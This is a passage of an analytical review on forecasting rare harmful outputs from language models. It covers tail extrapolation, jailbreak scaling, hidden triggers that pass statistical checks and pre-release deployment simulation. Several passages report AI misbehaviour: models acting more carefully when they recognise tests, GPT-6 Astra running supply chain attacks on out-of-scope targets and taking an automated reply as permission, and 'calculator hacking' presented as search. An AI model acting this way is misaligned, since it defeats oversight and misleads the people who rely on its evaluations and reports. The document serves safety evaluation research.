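The test covered 159 harmful requests, three kinds of attack, two target models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, the method forecast the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which assumes that each request's observed success rate is its true rate, had an average error of 12.04 points. It predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. But a request with a true rate of 1 in 500 has an 82% chance of no successes in 100 attempts and an 86% chance of at least one in 1,000.

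The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the random changes to letters succeeded less often on the first attempt than adversarial text written by a trained model, but had overtaken it by 15 attempts. A developer who compares defences using one attempt per request could misjudge which attack to worry about.

The forecasts by Feng and colleagues are more accurate than those for the worst query, but they extrapolate only tenfold in the main comparison and twentyfold in another, and they concern behaviour that is already common. The assumption of a Beta distribution is also doubtful in some cases. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports that a single Beta distribution did not fit its data, because some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt while others rarely succeeded. A Beta distribution also puts no requests at exactly θ = 0, so the predicted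 curve always rises towards 100%. If a model could never answer a fifth of the requests, for instance because it lacked the knowledge, the true curve would level off at 80%.

The judge's errors produce the opposite problem because they add up over repeated replies. According to *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a judge with a 1% error rate would wrongly count about 39.5% of requests as broken after 50 attempts. With more attempts the recorded rate would approach 100%, and an analyst could fit a smooth power law to a curve produced entirely by the judge's errors.

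### Use by developers

Most of the models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025. Eshra and colleagues estimated rare behaviour in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but they searched for extreme replies instead of extrapolating from a line, so their work doesn't test the Gumbel-tail method. There seems to be no published test of that method on a leading model released in 2026.

There also seems to be no public record of a developer basing a release decision on such a forecast. Anthropic's online summary of the work by Jones and colleagues describes it as a way for developers to act on rare risks before deployment, but mentions no case in which the company did so. Jones and colleagues also propose using the method after release. A developer could track the highest elicitation probability among incoming queries, refit the line as traffic grows, and estimate how much longer the deployment can continue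 at low risk. This would shorten each extrapolation and let the developer check earlier forecasts against what happened next. It would also require an elicitation probability for every query or a large sample, which takes a lot of compute unless a single pass through the model can provide it.

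## Checking whether a fitted tail is real

The Gumbel-tail method assumes the shape parameter ξ is 0. An analyst can drop that assumption and estimate ξ from test data, but small samples and badly scaled scores can then produce spurious differences between models. Zhou showed how this happens with four open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo.

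Each model wrote one continuation for each of 30,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a public test of how readily models produce offensive text. Detoxify, an automatic classifier, scored each continuation for toxicity from 0 to 1. Zhou then asked whether two models with the same average behaviour could still differ in ξ. If they could, the usual averages would miss a difference in their worst outputs.

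### Five checks, fixed in advance

Zhou set the rules before the full runs, so that the results could not influence them. A pair of models had to pass five checks:

| Check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Equal means | The 95% interval for the difference in mean score lies within ±0.10 |
| Equal tail averages | The 95% interval for the difference in the average of the worst tenth of scores lies within ±0.20 |
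| Enough exceedances | Each model has at least 500 observations above the threshold |
| Goodness of fit | A statistical test does not reject the generalized Pareto curve for either model |
| Stability across thresholds | For both models, ξ changes by less than 0.05 when the share of data above the threshold rises or falls by two percentage points |

A pair that passed all five counted as different only if the 95% intervals for its two ξ values did not overlap and the estimates differed by more than 0.10.

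The checks on averages are stricter than the usual test for a significant difference. With little data, that test rarely finds a difference, so almost any two models would count as equal. Zhou requires the whole interval to lie within the tolerance, and a small sample fails because its interval is too wide.

The number of exceedances needed follows from the standard error of ξ. For two models with n exceedances each, the difference between their estimates has a standard error of (1 + ξ)√(2/n). To detect a true difference Δ 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate, Δ must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

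n ≥ 2 × 2.8² × (1 + ξ)²/Δ².

For ξ near 0 and Δ = 0.10, n is about 1,570 per model. If the threshold marks the top 5% of scores, that takes 31,400 prompts, slightly more than Zhou used.

Zhou calls the recommended number of exceedances necessary but not sufficient, because the rule for declaring a difference is stricter than the test behind the formula. In simulations with about that many exceedances, the rule detected a true difference of 0.10 only about 46% of the time. It detected a true difference of about 0.15 in 80% of trials. When there was no difference, it wrongly declared a difference in at most 4% of trials.

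### A difference that disappeared with more data

In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou compared Qwen with and without random noise added to its input. The estimates of ξ differed by 0.28 (0.69 without noise and 0.97 with it). With 30,000 prompts, they differed by 0.009 (0.907 and 0.916).

The pilot had only 100 exceedances per version. By the formula above, the standard error of the difference was about 0.26, so a gap of 0.28 could easily have arisen by chance. The fits for both versions had passed the goodness-of-fit test, which measures how closely the fitted curve follows the data. With 100 points, many curves with quite different values of ξ follow the data closely enough to pass.

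### Heavy tails on a score that stops at 1

The estimates from the larger sample were stable but still misleading. On the raw 0-to-1 score, with the threshold at the top 5%, ξ was between 0.91 and 1.21 for the four models. A tail with ξ of 1 or more has an infinite average, which is impossible for a score that never exceeds 1. The goodness-of-fit test rejected the curve for three models but not for Qwen.

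The classifier computes an unbounded number, the logit, and converts it to a score s between 0 and 1. The logit is ln(s/(1 − s)), so a score of 0.003 has a logit of −5.8 and a score of 0.995 has a logit of 5.3. When s is small, it is nearly e raised to the logit, so if the logits have an exponential tail with scale σ, the small scores follow a power law with ξ = σ. The power law stops holding near 1, where the scores bunch together.

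The pile-up also distorts estimates at higher thresholds. For Mistral-Nemo, raising the threshold from the top 5% to the top 1% changed ξ from 1.21 to −1.01. Fourteen percent of the scores above the higher threshold exceeded 0.9. When many observations lie close to an upper limit, the best-fitting curve is almost flat and stops at that limit, which corresponds to ξ = −1.

Zhou refitted the curves to the logits. At the top 1%, the fits for all four models then passed the goodness-of-fit test, and ξ was −0.004 for Qwen, −0.055 for Llama-3.2-3B, −0.099 for Llama-3.1-8B and −0.179 for Mistral-Nemo. Zhou describes these tails as light, with ξ near 0. That is fair compared with 0.9, but the difference between 0 and −0.18 still matters for extrapolation. In the earlier example with 500 exceedances, changing ξ from 0 to −0.2 lowered the once-in-a-million level from 10.8σ to 4.4σ above the threshold.

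Elicitation probabilities also stop at 1, and the elicitation score ψ that Jones and colleagues use removes this limit much as the logit does. But rescaling the scores does not correct a classifier's mistakes. Detoxify gave 0.9956 to a fictional murder threat, 0.9951 to a football fan swearing about his club and 0.9978 to a quoted argument with a driver. Its highest scores reflect how certain it is that a text is toxic, not how much harm the text could do.

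### A result at one threshold out of five

Zhou next compared all six pairs of models on the logit scale at five thresholds, from the top 5% to the top 1%. One of the 30 comparisons appeared to show a real difference. At the top 3%, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B passed the first four checks, and their values of ξ differed by 0.139, with intervals that did not overlap.

The pair failed the stability check. Across a wider range of thresholds, Qwen's ξ had a standard deviation of 0.168, larger than the difference between the pair. Zhou writes that Qwen's estimates at the top 5% and top 1% each differed from the top 3% estimate by more than 0.05. But the published values at the top 3% and top 1% are 0.008 and −0.004, a difference of 0.012, so only the top 5% estimate can have differed by that much.

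The stability check would also reject many real tails. With 30,000 prompts, the top 1% contains only 300 observations, and sampling error alone moves ξ by about 0.05 between the top 3% and the top 1%. Two models whose logits followed the generalized Pareto curve exactly would fail the check about half the time. Zhou acknowledges that the tolerance is a rule of thumb.

The final comparison has a similar weakness. Zhou had planned to use the top 5% of raw scores but switched to the top 1% of logits, where the curve fitted all four models. That leaves 300 exceedances per model, below the required 500. The stability check also can't be run as written, because no threshold lies two percentage points higher. Five of the six pairs failed the checks on averages. The remaining pair, again Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B, differed by 0.095, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.06 to 0.25. The data are compatible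 with no difference or with one large enough to matter. Zhou says the study found no difference above the limit in the one pair it could compare, which does not show that none exists.

### How far one study generalises

Zhou repeated the analysis with a score that measures how improbable each continuation is under another model. This score has no upper limit, so the pile-up near 1 cannot occur. The generalized Pareto curve still failed the goodness-of-fit test for every model at all three thresholds. Many of the highest scores came from stray computer code, leftover formatting and stilted lists of instructions, whose scores may not share a tail with those of ordinary prose.

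The evidence comes from one author, one set of prompts and four fairly small models, and swearing is a mild harm. No difference in real model outputs has ever passed the checks, so only simulated data shows that they can recognise a genuine one. The errors the checks exposed can also occur in other studies, because any estimate from 100 exceedances is noisy, any score with a ceiling can cluster at its maximum, and any analyst who tries several thresholds can find one that gives an interesting answer.

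Extreme value distributions may fit other measures better. *Analyzing and Modeling LLM Response Lengths with Extreme Value Theory* (Jiao, Gao and colleagues, 2025) fitted them to the lengths of 14,301 GPT-4o replies. The lengths followed the Weibull type, which has an upper limit, and adding a generalized Pareto tail raised the share of variation explained from 0.998 to 0.9993. But that statistic covers the whole distribution, so it would barely change if the curve put the chance of an extremely long reply at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000.

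Zhou also asked a narrower question than a forecaster does, because a forecast can be useful even if all models have the same ξ. Values near 0 would mildly support the Gumbel-tail method, although toxicity scores are not elicitation probabilities. Precision is a harder problem for forecasters. With the recommended 1,570 exceedances and an estimated ξ of 0, the 95% interval for ξ is about ±0.05. If the threshold marks the top 5% of scores, that interval puts the once-in-a-million level between 8.4σ and 14.4σ above the threshold.

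### The CLEVER score and its critics

Researchers studying image classifiers had a similar dispute in 2018. A tiny change to a picture, often invisible to people, can make a classifier mistake one object for another, and developers wanted to know how large a change a classifier could withstand. A successful attack gives only an upper limit, since a better attack might work with a smaller change.

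In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed an estimate of a classifier's robustness that does not depend on any attack. Let g be the gap between the classifier's score for the correct label and its score for a wrong one, and let L be the most that g can fall per unit of change to the picture. A change smaller than g/L cannot make the wrong label win. If g is 6 and L is 12, the picture is safe against any change smaller than 0.5.

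The guarantee is exact if L is known, but finding L, the steepest slope around the picture, is impractical when the picture has 150,000 values. Weng and colleagues measured the slope at 500 batches of 1,024 random points near the picture and kept the largest slope from each batch. They fitted these 500 maxima with the extreme value distribution that has an upper limit, and used that limit as their estimate of L. They called the resulting estimate of g/L CLEVER.

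The fit passed a goodness-of-fit test for nearly every picture. But the CLEVER score was sometimes larger than a change that had already fooled the classifier, which is impossible for a true lower limit. This happened for 15% to 25% of pictures on Inception-v3, one of the large classifiers Weng and colleagues tested, depending on which wrong label was chosen, and for at most 4% on the other two large classifiers. They found that the excess was fairly small in the Inception-v3 cases. The true share of overestimates may be higher, because an attack can expose one only when it succeeds with a change smaller than the score.

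*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes a classifier whose robustness CLEVER greatly overestimates. The classifier first rounds every value in the picture to one of 255 levels per unit, so its output is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps. Slopes measured at random points are all zero, so CLEVER rates the classifier as extremely robust, although rounding has barely changed how easily an attacker can fool it.

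Weng and colleagues had assumed that the slope is limited, which rules out sudden jumps. Goodfellow met this condition by replacing each jump with a very steep ramp. If a random point lands on a ramp with probability one in a billion, all 512,000 measurements miss the ramps 99.95% of the time. He also pointed out that computer rounding can create flat stretches by accident, and that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens. He cautioned against treating an estimate of a bound as a bound.

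Later that year, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER*. They argued that the score is meant for a network's designers, who know about any rounding step. When calculating slopes, designers can treat the rounded picture as if it were the original, which lets them measure the slope of the classifier behind the rounding step. In a test of this method on a 121-layer classifier and 100 pictures, rounding lowered the average score for the easiest wrong label to reach from 0.142 to 0.102, so it no longer made the classifier look more robust. They concluded that this removed Goodfellow's concerns.

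The reply answers the staircase example, but it only works for an obstruction the designer knows about. Goodfellow had already accepted that a user who knew the cause might be able to correct for it. His remaining objection was about numerical errors that nobody has noticed, and a good score gives no reason to look for them.

Later work partly supports both sides. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) compared CLEVER's estimates of the steepest slope with those of a method whose results are mathematically guaranteed. CLEVER's were about 1% too low on average. In one series of measurements taken during training, however, CLEVER gave a slope of about 127 at one point and below 4 at every other. The guaranteed method showed that the 127 was an error, which had made the network look less robust than it was. Without the second method, nobody could have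 told whether the spike was real.

### A trigger that passes every check

Language models could also have a steep ramp. Suppose one query in 100 million contains a phrase that always makes a model give harmful instructions, and that similar phrases have no effect. If a developer tests 100,000 queries drawn from the same distribution as users' queries, the chance that none contains the phrase is (1 − 10⁻⁸)^100,000, or 99.9%.

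Suppose the developer can also measure each elicitation probability exactly, and the highest is one in 100 billion and the tenth-highest is one in a trillion. The Gumbel-tail method then gives an estimated elicitation probability of about 1 in 60 million for the worst query in a billion, and an estimated chance below 0.1% of any harmful output in the whole deployment. But a billion queries actually contain about ten triggers on average, and the chance of at least one is 99.995%.

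The fit would pass Zhou's checks. With the threshold at the top 5%, the test has 5,000 exceedances, more than three times the recommended number. If the ordinary queries follow the curve, the fit is good and ξ is stable. An otherwise identical model without the trigger would give exactly the same results on these 100,000 queries, so no analysis of those results can distinguish the two models.

The rule of three does remain valid here. After 100,000 clean replies, it limits the failure rate to 3 in 100,000, which allows 30,000 harmful outputs in a billion queries. The limit is correct but offers little reassurance. To have a good chance of encountering the trigger, the developer needs a far larger test:

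| Test queries | Chance that at least one contains the trigger |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 10 million | 9.5% |
| 100 million | 63% |
| 300 million | 95% |

Sampling more replies to each query doesn't help find a rare trigger, because queries without it are harmless however often the developer repeats them. Methods that approach a rare event in small steps also work poorly if queries close to the trigger look no more dangerous than ordinary ones.

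It is unclear how isolated real triggers are. If variations on a dangerous phrase also work occasionally, the pool contains more triggers, and some might appear in a test as near misses. If only one exact wording works, a test can include the same request in other words and still miss the trigger.

### Attackers who search

The trigger example assumes that users find the phrase by chance. If one user finds it and 1,000 others copy it, a billion queries contain about 1,010 triggers instead of ten. More test queries from the original pool would only improve the estimate of the rate before the copying.

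A model whose risk rises gradually towards a harmful query is easier to forecast but also easier to attack, because near misses help both analysts and attackers. Suppose the trigger is an eight-digit code, which has 100 million possibilities. An attacker who learns only whether the whole code is right needs about 50 million guesses on average. If the model's replies also reveal whether each digit is right, the attacker can find the code one digit at a time and needs at most 80 guesses. A random sample of queries shows how common the dangerous ones are but gives little indication of how quickly someone could find one.

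The misuse forecasts of Jones and colleagues leave out attackers who adapt. A developer could collect queries from such an attacker and fit the tail to those, but would need a new sample if the attacker found a new technique. Weng and colleagues similarly noted in 2018 that, for image classifiers, stronger attacks designed around particular defences had partly or completely broken many of those defences.

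Eshra and colleagues point out that red teaming, by contrast, shows where and how a model fails but gives no probability of failure under a stated source of queries. If a red team finds a reliable trigger, the developer knows the harm is possible and can try to fix it, whatever the fitted tail implies. If the team finds nothing, that result depends on its skill and effort, and no formula like the rule of three converts skill and effort into a failure rate.

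### Models that behave differently in tests

Relying on a fitted tail also means assuming that the model responds to a test query as it would to the same query from a user. This assumption would fail if the model were more careful when it recognised a test, even if the test queries and user queries were equally dangerous.

The size of the error depends on how often the model recognises a test. Suppose it recognises 99% of test queries as tests, regardless of how dangerous they are, and almost never misbehaves on those. The tail then comes almost entirely from the other 1%, so high scores appear about 100 times rarer than they will be in deployment. A forecast for 100 million queries would give the risk for a deployment of about one million.

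In the earlier worked example, the Gumbel-tail method estimated 5.4% for the worst query in a million. If that test had this problem, the correct figure would be the forecast for 100 million queries, about 19%. The tail would have the same shape in the test and in deployment, so ξ, the goodness of fit and the stability across thresholds would not reveal the error.

A developer who knew the 99% figure could correct for it. But a model might recognise dangerous test queries more often than harmless ones, since requests written for safety tests can be unusually blunt. If it recognised all the dangerous ones, the test would give no information about how it behaves with users, and adjusting the curve would not help.

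Making tests resemble real use would give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. Eshra and colleagues describe deployment simulation, an OpenAI method that estimates how often a model misbehaves in conversations like those it will meet after release. They note that it loses precision when the behaviour is very rare. After release, a developer could compare the rates of common faults, such as flattery, in tests and in real conversations. If flattery appeared in 2% of test replies and 4% of real ones, the developer would know that the test did not represent real use. Equal rates would be weaker evidence that it did, because a model could flatter users equally often in both settings and still be more careful about dangerous requests in tests.

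## What happens to the estimate when the model changes

A tail fitted to test results describes one model answering one pool of queries. A new version of the model may answer the same queries differently. Users may also send it different queries because they have found new uses for it. The new version may also be able to do harmful things that the old one could not do no matter how often someone asked. The fitted tail is much more reliable after some of these changes than after others.

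### Different answers to the same queries

In the worked example of the Gumbel-tail method, −ln p for the worst query shrinks by a quarter with each tenfold increase in queries, so p is 5.4% for the worst of a million queries and 29% for the worst of a billion.

If a new version of the model lowers −ln p by a quarter at every quantile, the effect is the same as ten times as many queries, so the forecast elicitation probability of the worst query in a million rises from 5.4% to 11%. If instead the new version matches the old one up to the one-in-1,000 query, but beyond it −ln p shrinks by 35% per tenfold increase in queries rather than 25%, the worst query in a billion has an elicitation probability of 59%.

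| Elicitation probability | Old version | New version, −ln p a quarter lower everywhere | New version, steeper beyond 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth-highest of 1,000 test queries | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Highest of 1,000 test queries | 0.1% | 0.56% | 0.1% |
| Worst query in a million | 5.4% | 11% | 15% |
| Worst query in a billion | 29% | 40% | 59% |

A test of 1,000 queries would detect the even shift, since the tenth-highest elicitation probability rises tenfold. It could not detect the steeper tail, because both versions give the same results on those queries. Even if the steeper tail began inside the test, it would be hard to detect. A slope fitted to ten scores has a standard error of about a third of its value, so the difference between the two slopes here is smaller than its own standard error. If the steeper line passed through the same highest query, the other nine queries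 would also have lower probabilities. The tenth-highest would be 0.0024% instead of 0.01%, so the new version would look safer in the test even though it is riskier in use.

In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, ran three OpenAI models through a security test inside a simulation. It counted how often each one completed a supply chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people rely on, against targets outside the test's scope. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never did so, GPT-5.6 Sol did in 6.3% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%.

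Those percentages would fit 3 and 14 attacks in 48 runs. If GPT-5.5 also had 48 runs, with no attacks, the 95% upper limit on its rate would have been about 6%. As a forecast, that limit would have been roughly right for GPT-5.6 Sol but nearly five times too low for GPT-6 Astra. An analyst starting from GPT-5.6 Sol would also have had to extrapolate a long way, since going from 6.3% to 29.2% on the worked example's line takes about 650 times as many queries. This comparison is loose because AISI measured an average over runs in a simulation, not a quantile over many different queries.

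AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, and it said the main limitation was that the model may have known it was in a simulation. Besides attacking at a different rate, the newer model, GPT-6 Astra, often asked for permission, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval.

OpenAI reported that, in its own alignment tests, Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. But a new version can improve on most behaviours and get worse on one. A developer who then adjusted every old estimate by the same factor would move some of them in the wrong direction.

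### Different queries

A model can become riskier even if its answer to every query stays the same. Suppose one in a million ordinary queries produces a harmful output. After an upgrade, 1% of traffic moves to long autonomous tasks, and one in 1,000 of these produces a harmful output. The overall rate rises from 1 to about 11 in a million. A test set drawn from the previous year's traffic contains none of these tasks, so the tail fitted to it describes only the other 99% of traffic.

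Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how much changes in conversations between releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series affected their forecasts of misbehavior. They had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment and from GPT-5.2's, and compared how often it misbehaved in each of 20 ways. If the change in conversations had been the only source of error, their worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

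That is a modest shift for a forecast of rare harm, but the data are biased toward small changes. They cover ChatGPT conversations and leave out business use, the programming tool Codex and conversations with file attachments, where new uses of a more capable model are likely to appear first. The study also covers normal use, whereas attackers change their queries on purpose and improve when stronger models become available to write the attacks.

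### Abilities the old version lacked

AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack without help. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take human experts about 20 hours. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later checkpoint (a saved state of the model) finished it in 6 of 10. The later checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a range that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI describes the later checkpoint's cyber results as stronger. With only ten attempts each, though, equally able models could easily score 3 and 6.

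When a task has many steps, a small improvement at each step can look like a new ability. Suppose a model completes each of 32 steps with probability s, independently of the others, so it finishes the task with probability s³². At s = 0.90, that is 3.4%. A finishing rate of 30% needs s = 0.963, and a rate of 60% needs s = 0.984. The rise from 3 to 6 finished attacks in 10 therefore corresponds to a fall in the failure rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6%.

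In this simple model the number of completed steps has an exponential tail, so an analyst could extrapolate from attacks that stalled. If 18.5% of runs get through 16 steps, 0.185² or 3.4% should get through 32. But real steps differ in difficulty. Cooling Tower has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), yet the later checkpoint solved it less often than the 32-step range. Suppose the old version completes step 20 once in 10,000 attempts, the new version completes it nine times in ten, and the two do equally well on the other 31 steps. The new version is then 9,000 times as likely to finish. Runs that stalled before step 20 contain no information about the difference at that step.

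In December 2026 AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no attack path that the designers planted. The model receives only the objective of recovering a password code that gives control of the research systems. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12.

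If GPT-5.6 Sol had 12 attempts and failed them all, the 95% upper limit on its chance of success was 22%. GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes imply a chance of at least 76%, so even the upper limit from the older model would have been too low for the newer one. AISI, which built the range, had also wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) adds that AISI had not previously seen models carry out original, experimental security research on their own, as these two did.

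The test conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a well-defended company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists disabled safeguards, no security team responding to the attack, a Windows protection that AISI had turned off, and a router misconfiguration that let the models reach internal services directly. These conditions limit what the result implies for real networks, but they explain much less of the difference between the models.

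Another problem is that success rates cannot show further improvement once a model reaches 100%. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded every time, but the median run took 42.6 hours and $429 for the first, and 15.4 hours and $168 for the second. An analyst has to use a measure such as cost to see that change. Measured ability also depends on the budget. AISI found that raising the limit on an agent's computing changes the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, so a model that never does something in a test may have run out of budget.

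### Refitting for every version

The most direct remedy is to repeat the test and the fit for each new version. This assumes very little about how the versions are related. If the new version answers the same queries differently, repeating the test captures the change as reliably as the original test measured the old version. It doesn't account for new uses unless the developer also replaces the test queries, and it can miss a new ability that nobody thought to test.

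The developer has to test the version that users will receive. Anthropic's partners received the later checkpoint of Mythos Preview, so the earlier result of 3 in 10 came from a weaker model than the one in use. Testing both versions on the same queries also makes the comparison more precise, because any luck in the choice of queries then affects both.

Jones and colleagues fitted a separate line for each model and did not try to apply one model's line to another. Each refit is subject to all the errors of a single forecast, including the occasional very large ones, and starts again from a small sample.

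### Capability as a covariate

If a measured quantity explains how the tail changes from version to version, the developer can include it in the fit, as a hydrologist includes the urban share of a river's catchment. The obvious candidate is the model's general capability. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested how well capability predicts the success of jailbreaks. They removed the safety training from 22 open models and used them to attack 29 models, in more than 600 attacker-target pairs.

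For each target they measured the attack success rate A, the share of 50 harmful requests that an attacker got the target to answer within up to 25 attempts, and kept the best of four attack methods. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. The capability gap δ is the log odds of the attacker's score minus the log odds of the target's score. Their model is

ln(A/(1 − A)) = kδ + b,

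and the median fit across targets has k = 1.73 and b = −0.79.

When the attacker and target have equal scores, δ is 0 and the formula gives a success rate of 31%. Panfilov and colleagues represent a human attacker by a score of 0.898. The formula gives this attacker a 64% success rate against a target that scores 0.80, and 11% against one that scores 0.95. The formula also covers a target that stays the same while attackers improve. If the target scores 0.60 and the best available attacker's score goes from 0.50 to 0.62, the success rate rises from 18% to 34%. A developer may therefore need to revise the estimate for an old version when somebody else releases a new model.

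The evidence for this covariate is fairly good within the range tested. A curve fitted to the Qwen2.5 family closely predicted attack success rates against closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI that were not used in the fit. Those models were all more capable than every attacker, so the curve was not checked on targets weaker than their attackers. The four earliest Llama models were far harder to break than their scores implied, but later Llama models were not. A developer who extrapolated from the early models would have underestimated the risk of their successors. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that the early models' safety training explains this, and developers rarely publish how much safety training they do.

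Small errors in the score also matter more as models approach the top of the scale. Moving a target's score from 0.93 to 0.97 changes the odds of a successful attack by a factor of 4.7. An analyst using the score as a covariate would soon need a harder test and then a new fit.

The direction of the effect depends on the behaviour. A more capable target is harder for a fixed attacker to jailbreak, but in AISI's simulations the newest model carried out the most unrequested attacks. A developer would therefore have to fit the covariate separately for each behaviour. The jailbreak formula also describes only an average success rate over 50 requests, and gives no information about the one-in-a-million query.

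AISI has tried using calendar time as a covariate. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cybersecurity task that models complete with 80% reliability was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. Task length would grow 2.8 times in a year at the first rate and 5.9 times at the second, so the revision roughly doubled the one-year forecast. Help Net Security reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then significantly outperformed the faster trend, and that AISI could not tell whether this was a one-time departure from the trend or the start of a new one.

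A developer or regulator might also use today's leading closed model to forecast the performance of open models, which anyone can download and modify. AISI found that recent open models performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. But it cautions that this result cannot be used to predict whether open models will repeat the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### Carrying confidence over from the old version

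Engineers who replace software in a safety-critical system often believe that the new version is better than the old one, and want to use the old version's record as evidence for the new one. Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao worked on this problem in 2020. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), they considered a system that replaces an older one in the same environment, and a system that moves to a new environment after operating in a previous one. For an AI model, the first case changes the answers and the second changes the queries.

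The approach is a form of conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior distribution, which states how probable the assessor considers each possible failure rate before testing, and few assessors can justify one. The conservative version needs only a few statements that the assessor can defend. The assessor then considers every prior consistent with those statements and reports the result least favourable to the system.

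Suppose a developer is 95% sure, after a long record, that the old version's rate of harmful outputs was at most one in a million, and 90% sure that the new version is no worse. The chance that either belief is wrong is at most 15%, so the developer can be at least 85% sure that the new version's rate is at most one in a million. The least favourable prior assigns 85% probability to a rate of exactly one in a million and 15% to whichever higher rate gives the most pessimistic estimate.

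| Clean tests of the new version | Highest chance of at least one harmful output in the next 100,000 queries |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| 3,000 | 21.5% |
| 300,000 | 11% |

After 3,000 clean tests, the failure rate that most damages the estimate is about 4 in 100,000. A model with that rate would usually pass 3,000 tests but would almost certainly fail at least once in 100,000 queries. Doubt about the new version nearly disappears only when the tests outnumber the coming queries. After 300,000 tests, the chance of a failure is 11%, and most of that comes from the rate of one in a million, which alone gives a 9.5% chance.

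Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive worst-case probabilities of this kind for software whose failures follow a Bernoulli process, meaning that each use fails independently with the same probability. Their results hold even if the developer chooses the prior distribution badly, but not if the 90% is wrong. That figure is the weak point for language models, because a newer version can do worse on some measure than an older one, as happened with the later Llama models and the supply chain attacks by GPT-6 Astra. A developer would need a separate belief for every behaviour, and the old version's record supports no belief about an ability that version lacked.

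### Replaying real conversations before release

OpenAI's deployment simulation forecasts how often a new model will misbehave, without using a covariate or a belief about improvement. Williams and colleagues take recent conversations with the current model, remove its last reply and have the unreleased model write a new one. Another model grades the new replies, and the share that show misbehaviour is the forecast for deployment. After release, they measure the same behaviours in real traffic and compare the results with the forecast. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

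In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast error is a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 messages would typically get a forecast of about 7 or 15. Errors in the tail were roughly ten times larger. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute this error, and most of their other large ones, to differences between the replay and the real system, which engineers may be able to fix.

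Predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, partly because common faults stay common from one version to the next. A harder test is to compare replaying with a forecast that every rate will stay the same as for the previous model. Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that replaying would beat this no-change forecast, but the data did not support it for GPT-5.4, where replaying was better for 11 of the 20 behaviours. Replaying did better where a forecast matters most, beating the no-change forecast on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. They fixed the forecasts before looking at the real measurements, but they had updated the method after GPT-5.4 was public.

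For behaviours whose rates changed that much, replaying also correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Replaying handles evaluation awareness fairly well too. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly all of the traditional tests.

OpenAI found that an automated search of the replayed replies would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it. This is the best evidence so far that replaying can catch a new behaviour, but it is retrospective, and calculator hacking was fairly common.

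OpenAI says it can't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a behaviour just below that limit would occur almost 5,000 times daily. A developer could try to estimate the rates of rarer behaviours by measuring the new version's elicitation probability on each replayed conversation and fitting a tail to the highest values. This would combine realistic queries with extrapolation, but it seems that no one has published a test of it.

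Outside testers cannot access private conversations. OpenAI repeated the exercise with roughly 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection, and cautioned that older public conversations may not bring out the same failures as current traffic. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

### Refitting during deployment

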